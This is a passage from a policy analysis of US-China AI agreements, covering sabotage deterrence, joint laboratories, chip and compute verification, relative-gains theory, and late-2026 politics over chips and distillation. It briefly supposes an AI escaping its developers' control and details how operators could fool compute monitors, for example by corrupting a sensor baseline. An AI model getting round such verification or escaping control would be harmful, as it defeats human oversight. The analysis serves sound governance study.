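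The draft's ban on some AI research may be even harder to enforce than its limit on training. Scher and colleagues include the ban because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit useless. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. But monitoring researchers helps less if AI systems do much of the research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

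### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate its rivals, or that might escape its control, another country would disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side in a nuclear standoff attacks because both would be destroyed. They argue that it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

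The threats would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its data or training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centres' cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the buildings. The last step would be a wider conflict. To keep deterrence stable, both powers would have to tell each other what would provoke each step, agree not to fortify their data centres, and build them away from cities.

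No one knows where the line lies between a normal AI project and a threatening one. A training run can look much the same from outside whether it will produce a better office assistant or a model that speeds up weapons research. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary project if it acts early. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections, because a country with an ordinary project would want to prove that it is ordinary. This is a good reason to allow inspectors in, but it means that deterrence by sabotage needs much the same verification as a treaty.

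Secret sabotage also works badly as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail unpredictably, which helps an attacker avoid detection. But if Chinese engineers mistake an American attack for a software fault, the attack may delay their project without discouraging them from starting another. They could also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate. The incident channel might help, but a government that had sabotaged a rival's model would have a strong reason to lie about it.

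The threat of sabotage probably makes a sudden, open attempt at AI dominance riskier for the country making it. The threat is much less useful against the present rivalry, because both countries improve their models every few months and no single release seems important enough to risk a war over.

### A joint project

Some researchers propose that countries build advanced AI together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. In the most ambitious version, the United States and China would move their largest training runs to a joint laboratory and forbid such runs elsewhere. Both countries would have staff there and receive the results, so neither would gain by finishing first. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. Hendrycks and colleagues say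 the idea has attracted relatively little interest from policymakers, and compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946.

In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic work. It offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The United States and China would face a similar argument about timing. The United States would want proof that China had no secret project before sharing its best AI methods, and China would want those methods before opening its data centres.

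A joint laboratory could also give both countries knowledge they could use to race each other. A physicist who leaves CERN takes few secrets because CERN publishes its results, but an engineer who left a joint AI laboratory would know how to build the best models in the world. Someone might also copy the models. If the project collapsed, the country that had been behind would be much closer to the leader, and in Gan's model, near equals find an agreement harder to keep.

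Supporters of a joint laboratory could answer that the two countries can divide control of it. The laboratory could encrypt its models so that using them requires keys from both countries, and give each country access to the finished service but not the underlying files. This would protect the models fairly well, but not the engineers' knowledge of how to build them. The two governments would also still need inspectors to check that neither had a second project. A joint centre for safety testing is more realistic, because it could work while the rivalry continued and would reveal less about how to build a model.

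### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, divides verification into several tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and follows the rules. They must also check that known data centres do no undeclared work and that nobody is hiding chips elsewhere.

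New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip's identity at the factory and check it again after packaging and installation. They would have to cover China's own factories too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chip counts at data centres as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site as feasible within two.

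Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain untraced, enough for around 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. Those chips probably have many different owners, though nobody can be sure.

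Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One program for searching satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 32,000 chips in the example would be fairly easy to find if they were all in one ordinary data centre, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

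Chips could also help to prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. A chip in Beijing could not pass that test from a server in Singapore. But an owner can disconnect a chip or refuse to update its software, and the test would not reveal what the chip was computing. The test would be more useful against smuggling than against a government hiding its own chips.

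### Checking what the chips computed

A power meter may not catch hidden training, even though an operator cannot easily fake the electricity its data centre uses. The energy needed for an operation depends on the type of numbers, the data and the chip's settings, so a dishonest operator can do its declared work with less energy and use what it saves on secret work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how much work an Nvidia A100 could hide from a power meter. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. If that 41% held across a large site and all the hidden work helped to train a model, about 100,000 A100s could hide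 a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

The bound fell to 5.9% when the inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator had to accept other restrictions. Hiding the same training run would then take about 700,000 A100s. A power meter is therefore useful mainly alongside other checks.

More detailed electrical measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. A program learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or running a finished model, then flagged anything different. It had no access to the model or to examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson mixed into ordinary work, typically within three seconds, far faster than the deadlines in the repeated game require.

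The test involved one chip and a very small model, and the hypothetical cheater did not adjust its methods to fool the program. The program gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might solve this by looking for many chips that raise alarms at the same time, because a large run uses thousands at once.

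Recording the normal pattern honestly is harder. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level could make one kind of hidden training undetectable. The system raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip during the recording, which is much more intrusive than attaching a sensor.

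Inspectors could confirm what a cluster computed by repeating parts of the work. The operator would save copies of its model during training and give the inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors would then choose training stages at random. Inside the data centre, a small set of computers secured by both countries would repeat those stages and report only whether the results matched.

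If the operator has lied about 5% of the stages and inspectors repeat 60 stages chosen at random, the chance that they miss every lie is 0.95^60, or about 5%. They do not have to repeat the whole run or take the model away. However, both countries would need to trust the checking computers, and some AI calculations give slightly different results each time. This method also cannot reveal work that the operator never declared.

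Records of a data centre's outside connection would close some of that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to log all data entering or leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare it with the operator's account. The method does not detect hidden data centres.

Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. The table lists Ansari's maturity ratings beside the other studies' estimates.

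| Method | Readiness | What it can miss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records from cloud companies | Available now | Chips that a company owns and runs itself | Ansari |
| Satellite images | Work now for sites of about 10,000 H100s | Small or deliberately hidden sites | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Mostly available now | Secrets that loyal staff keep | Baker and colleagues |
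| Chip counts at data centres | Within a year | Chips at undeclared sites | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Power meters | Available now for rough checks | Work disguised to use the expected energy | Ansari |
| Sensors on a chip's power supply | Tested on one H200 | Training, if the operator corrupts the baseline | Kimpson |
| Repeated training stages | Still need research and trusted computers | Work the operator never declared | Baker and colleagues |
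| Meters built into chips | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread | Older chips without meters | Ansari |

Neither country is likely to trust sensors that only the other has built. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it would benefit if the government agreed.

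### Inspection and military secrets

A country might refuse to be monitored by even a perfect sensor. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring explains why states seldom limit their weapons, even though an agreement could save both sides the cost of an arms race. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival attack it.

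Suppose inspectors need to see 60% of a country's military programme to catch cheating, but its generals think that revealing more than 40% would leave it open to attack. No agreement is possible, even if both countries want one. An agreement would become possible if a better sensor let inspectors catch cheating by seeing only 30%, or if stronger defences let the generals safely reveal 70%.

The range of inspections that both sides would accept may be particularly narrow for data centres, or may not exist. The same buildings can serve hospitals, intelligence agencies and armies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this overlap complicates arms control, because governments want to restrict military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. An inspector looking for banned AI training might learn which military units rent the chips and how much computing they use in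 a crisis. If inspectors also read the training code, they could learn methods that would help their own country's laboratories.

A full register of data centres would also give each country a list of the other's sites to target. This is a serious problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want more transparency in a world where each country is preparing to sabotage the other's projects. Satellites and company announcements already reveal many of the largest sites, so a register would mainly expose the smaller and secret ones, which inspectors most need to know about.

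The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a useful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, each could station inspectors outside a former missile factory in the other country. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving the factory and x-ray some of them, but could not go inside. The missiles were big and the treaty banned every one of them, so inspectors could find a violation at the gate without learning what else the factory made.

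Gate inspections would work nearly as well for counting AI chips as they did for missiles under the INF Treaty. But they would not show what the chips were doing, or detect a trained model being sent out over a network cable. The treaty banned a class of missiles, whereas a compute limit would allow a data centre to run a model but forbid it from training a larger one. To check this, inspectors would need sensors inside the building, close to the work that governments most want to protect.

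Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Sealed sensors that report only whether the work matches what was declared would protect much of the secret information. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably call its forbidden project a sensitive site, so inspectors would have the least access to the sites they most needed to check. The two countries could first try the sensors on commercial data centres, where a mistake would expose fewer military secrets, and see whether engineers on either side could fool them.

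## Why agreements are hard to reach and keep

Better sensors would make compliance with an agreement easier to verify, but other obstacles would remain. A government may reject a deal it could verify because the other side would gain more, or sign one that its own officials and legislators later undo. The United States and China also disagree about what counts as cheating, and perhaps about what they are racing to achieve.

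### When the other side gains more

A deal that would benefit both countries can still fail because it would benefit one of them more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) makes the classic argument that a government has to consider who will come out stronger, as well as whether it will gain, because no authority stands above states to protect them and a partner may later become an enemy.

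Grieco expressed a state's concern about its partner gaining more as a formula. If a deal brings a state a gain of V and its partner a gain of W, the state values the deal at V − k(W − V), where k measures how much it cares about the gap. Suppose a deal would bring the United States 2 and China 5. If k is 1, the United States values the deal at 2 − 3, or −1, and refuses it, even though the deal would leave it better off. With that k, it refuses any deal that brings China more than twice the US gain.

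The two governments can sometimes even out the gains. China could give the US 1.5 through a concession on something else, leaving each country with 3.5. The Board of Trade's planned tariff cuts similarly avoid the problem because they are about equal in each direction. Gains in AI research are harder to even out because an engineer who has learned a method cannot give back part of that knowledge.

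Concern about relative gains also changes the payoffs in the stag hunt described earlier, where joint restraint is worth 3 and a mutual race 1. A country that dislikes being behind values holding back alone at −2k instead of 0. If it also wants to be ahead, it values racing alone at 2 + 2k instead of 2. The table shows how likely a country must think the other is to hold back before it will hold back too.

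| k | Minds only being behind | Also wants to be ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | Races whatever the other does |

A country that only fears falling behind can still keep an agreement if it trusts the other enough. If it also wants to be ahead, and k (the weight it gives to the gap between its gains and the other's) is above 0.5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Grieco thought states were mainly defensive, but his formula counts being ahead as a benefit, as do the stated aims of both governments. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for a government with a discount factor of 0.9, a k of 0.5 would cut the time available to catch a cheat from 10 rounds to four.

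#### Where the fear comes from

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that Grieco had built the fear of a rival gaining more into states' preferences instead of explaining it. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains, but a rival that pulls ahead may later use its strength to attack. If war would do little enough damage to be worth fighting, a state cannot safely let its rival gain more. If war would do too much damage, the gap hardly matters and the two can cooperate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so on this view k, Grieco's term for how much a state minds a rival's larger gains, should usually be small between them.

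But a country can benefit from superior strength without fighting. In Fearon's model (*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, 2018), arms also influence how states settle disputes. With much better AI for cyberattacks, China might get its way more often over Taiwan or the South China Sea, even if neither side wanted a war.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern over relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less when more states are involved or the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. With more states, a deal that puts the United States slightly further behind China in some field may also put it further ahead of everyone else. This is only modestly reassuring for AI, because two countries are far ahead of the rest, and Snidal accepted that relative gains could still affect cooperation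 when a few states dominate.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to care about one state gaining more than another.

#### How much a lead must be worth

Suppose a deal is worth V to the United States but raises the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by q, and such a lead would do the United States harm equal to L. Refusing the deal makes sense only if q × L is greater than V. If the deal raises that chance by one percentage point, the harm would have to be more than 100 times the deal's value to justify refusing, and if it raises the chance by ten points, more than ten times.

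Warning each other about AI incidents barely affects which country leads, so the fear that the other country will gain more is a poor reason to refuse. Sharing training methods or selling chipmaking machines could affect the lead a great deal. The harm from falling behind also depends on how long the other country's lead lasts. A lead of about seven months, like the current American one, matters much less than a permanent one.

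Grieco's argument is strong if AI speeds up AI research enough to make the leader's advantage permanent, or if a lead would let one country disable the other's nuclear forces. Powell's reassurance about the damage war would do would then no longer hold. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But a government that expects such an outcome also has the most to gain from a limit that stops both countries before they reach it. It should be much more interested in deals that restrain both countries, while being very wary of any that help its rival build AI.

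### Politics in Washington and Beijing

In November 2026 the US Treasury and Commerce departments clashed publicly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House meeting two days after the midterm elections why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department denied that the exchange took place. But Bessent then complained openly that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted to act and that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

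Lutnick's department had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. According to Curi and Caputo's sources, he held back because he feared escalating the trade war. This restraint probably helped the truce survive, but the truce never required it, so another official could resume the listings without breaking any promise.

Trump declined to choose between the two secretaries. He said one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup", and called both views acceptable, AsiaOne reported. The Commerce Department then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule on overseas data centres and directed its release. Bessent also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so he is asking China to report its accidents while pressing for tougher enforcement against it.

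Beijing therefore has trouble interpreting American policy. If it sees each new restriction as one department's project, it can wait for Trump to overrule the department and is less likely to retaliate. But it also has less reason to believe an American promise, since the department that has to carry it out may disagree with it.

#### Congress

Members of both parties want tighter AI export controls than Trump does. Senate Democrats pressed him about the controls as Xi arrived in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and analysts expect this to widen the gap between Congress and a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing (*How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026)).

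A scandal at Nvidia strengthened the case against selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, the main advocate of those sales, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the revelations had cast doubt on the argument for sales. The department filed its new rule four days after Huang's resignation. Officials could hardly have written the rule in four days, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

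On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said one of the main questions was why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

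On the day of the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, backed a set of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His endorsement mattered more than the hearing itself. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put three of the bills into the annual defence bill. One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

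In 2018 the two chambers of Congress dropped a provision restoring the ZTE ban from the same annual bill. The current attempt looks much more likely to succeed. An 18-month ban starting in January would last until the middle of 2028, covering most of what remains of Trump's term, and during that time he could not offer Xi Blackwell chips in a deal.

That could also help negotiations a little. Trump could truthfully tell Xi that he had no power to give more, and Beijing would know that it could not bargain for one class of chips, whereas the ZTE penalty and the Huawei listing had both looked negotiable. The ban would mainly hurt larger bargains in which China accepted limits or inspections and wanted better hardware in return. It would not affect the incident channel, which does not require the US to supply chips.

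#### Companies

Nvidia has lobbied hard for sales. Huang won Trump's approval for the H200, which frustrated some national security officials, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026). The company also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom.

Companies that buy or rent out chips have interests of their own. In 2025 Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft supported a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Amodei of Anthropic has argued on security grounds for strict chip controls, which also hold back his company's Chinese competitors. Huang also makes a strategic argument, that China should depend on American technology. Officials hear both arguments more often and more forcefully because of the commercial interests behind them, though those interests do not make either argument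 wrong.

A limit on training would be a harder political fight than chip controls, because it could cost both Nvidia and AI developers money. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and developers would have to delay their next models. Some leading developers have asked the government to support tools for pacing AI, which suggests that they might accept a limit if it bound everyone, but they have not yet had to accept one that cost them anything.

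#### The 2027 party congress

Xi has fewer public opponents, but he is also approaching a Communist Party congress that will choose the leadership in 2027. Observers widely expect him to secure a fourth term. Purges continue, and on 24 November the authorities opened an investigation into a fourth member of the current Politburo, The Straits Times reported.

Xi therefore has good reason to avoid a crisis with the United States, and as good a reason to avoid looking as if he is giving in to it. Extending an existing truce helps him avoid a crisis without looking weak, but letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much harder to present as a success. After the congress he may have more freedom, and probably five more years in office, while Trump has to leave in January 2029. In the repeated game, how quickly inspectors must work depends on the less patient leader, who by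 then will probably be the American one.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi came to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web.

A company can distil a rival's model by collecting its answers to a great many questions, without seeing its files or training data. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks in July as a standard technique. They have a point, because developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek published several such models in 2025. Distillation is also not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about distilling models without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the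 use of their models' answers to build competing products.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation helps China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, mentioned earlier, partly supports both views. It implies that distillation is worth three to six months, which is a large part of such a small gap, but a company only nine months behind without distillation must be doing most of the work itself.

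Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because it needs a strong model to learn from. A model trained on another's answers can occasionally surpass it. If the United States stopped distillation completely, China would probably fall a few months further behind, and American companies would still face competition from Chinese researchers.

The dispute over distillation makes agreements harder because the two governments have never agreed on a rule about it. The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement only if both sides can recognise a violation. If Washington tightens chip controls to punish distillation, American officials will see a response to theft, while Chinese officials will see an attack on companies that did what everyone does. China may then retaliate, and each side will think the other cheated first. Distillation is also hard to prove, because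 a company can spread its questions over thousands of accounts, and the records that would expose the pattern belong to American companies that compete with the accused.

A narrower rule might work better. The two governments could agree to act against companies that use false identities or stolen accounts to get the answers, rather than against distillation itself. Beijing could accept this without admitting that distillation is wrong, and American companies could do much of the enforcement by checking their customers' identities. But if the American official is right about distillation's value, China would be giving up something important and would want a concession in return. Trump and Xi still agreed to the AI dialogue that same month, so the dispute evidently does not prevent every kind of agreement.

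### Is China in the same race?

American supporters of racing often assume that China is trying to build AI far more capable than people as fast as it can. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese state is doing this. He has argued that the race is largely rhetorical and warned that belief in a race could help to create one. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back only if the other does too, such talk can be enough to make American officials doubt that China will hold back. They then race, and Chinese officials who see this have good reason to follow.

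Much of Chinese policy fits his view. The State Council's "AI Plus" targets are about how widely people use AI, and none requires the world's most capable model. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

China's handling of the H200 is more telling, because it meant giving up computing power. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, but Chinese customs was still blocking them in September (Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The total would have been about 750,000 chips, enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations on the assumptions used earlier. Turning them away makes more sense for a government that wants its own chip industry in ten years than for one that expects the race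 to end in two or three.

Those who think the race is real can point to China's spending, its companies' stated goals and its military interest in AI. China's third state chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described human-level general AI as his company's aim. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology, and that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek's models.

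This is strong evidence that China is competing hard, but weaker evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. The chip fund is meant to make China self-sufficient as much as to speed up its progress, and an army can put existing models into vehicles without wanting a superhuman one. Alibaba's plan is about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $200 billion that Amazon expected to invest across its whole business in 2026.

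Laboratories and governments may differ more in their aims for AI than the two countries do. Leading laboratories in both countries say they want to build general AI or something beyond it. Both governments want to lead, but their published plans give a lot of space to adoption, industry and military use. This offers little reassurance, because if a Chinese laboratory came close to a major breakthrough, the state could quickly give it more chips and electricity, and American officials might find out late.

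Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, limits on AI may not be easier to negotiate. Stan reported that Beijing had dismissed the American industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering. A government racing for superintelligence might say that to avoid being held back, but so might one that does not expect superintelligence soon. The second government would give up little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, but it would also see little danger in them. It might therefore agree only in return for something it values more, such as the chipmaking machines that Washington least wants to sell.

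China's behaviour should be better evidence than speeches of whether it is sprinting on AI. The case that it is would become much stronger if customs officers began letting in hundreds of thousands of H200 chips, or if the state gathered the country's best chips in one laboratory. As far as public sources show, neither had happened by early December 2026.
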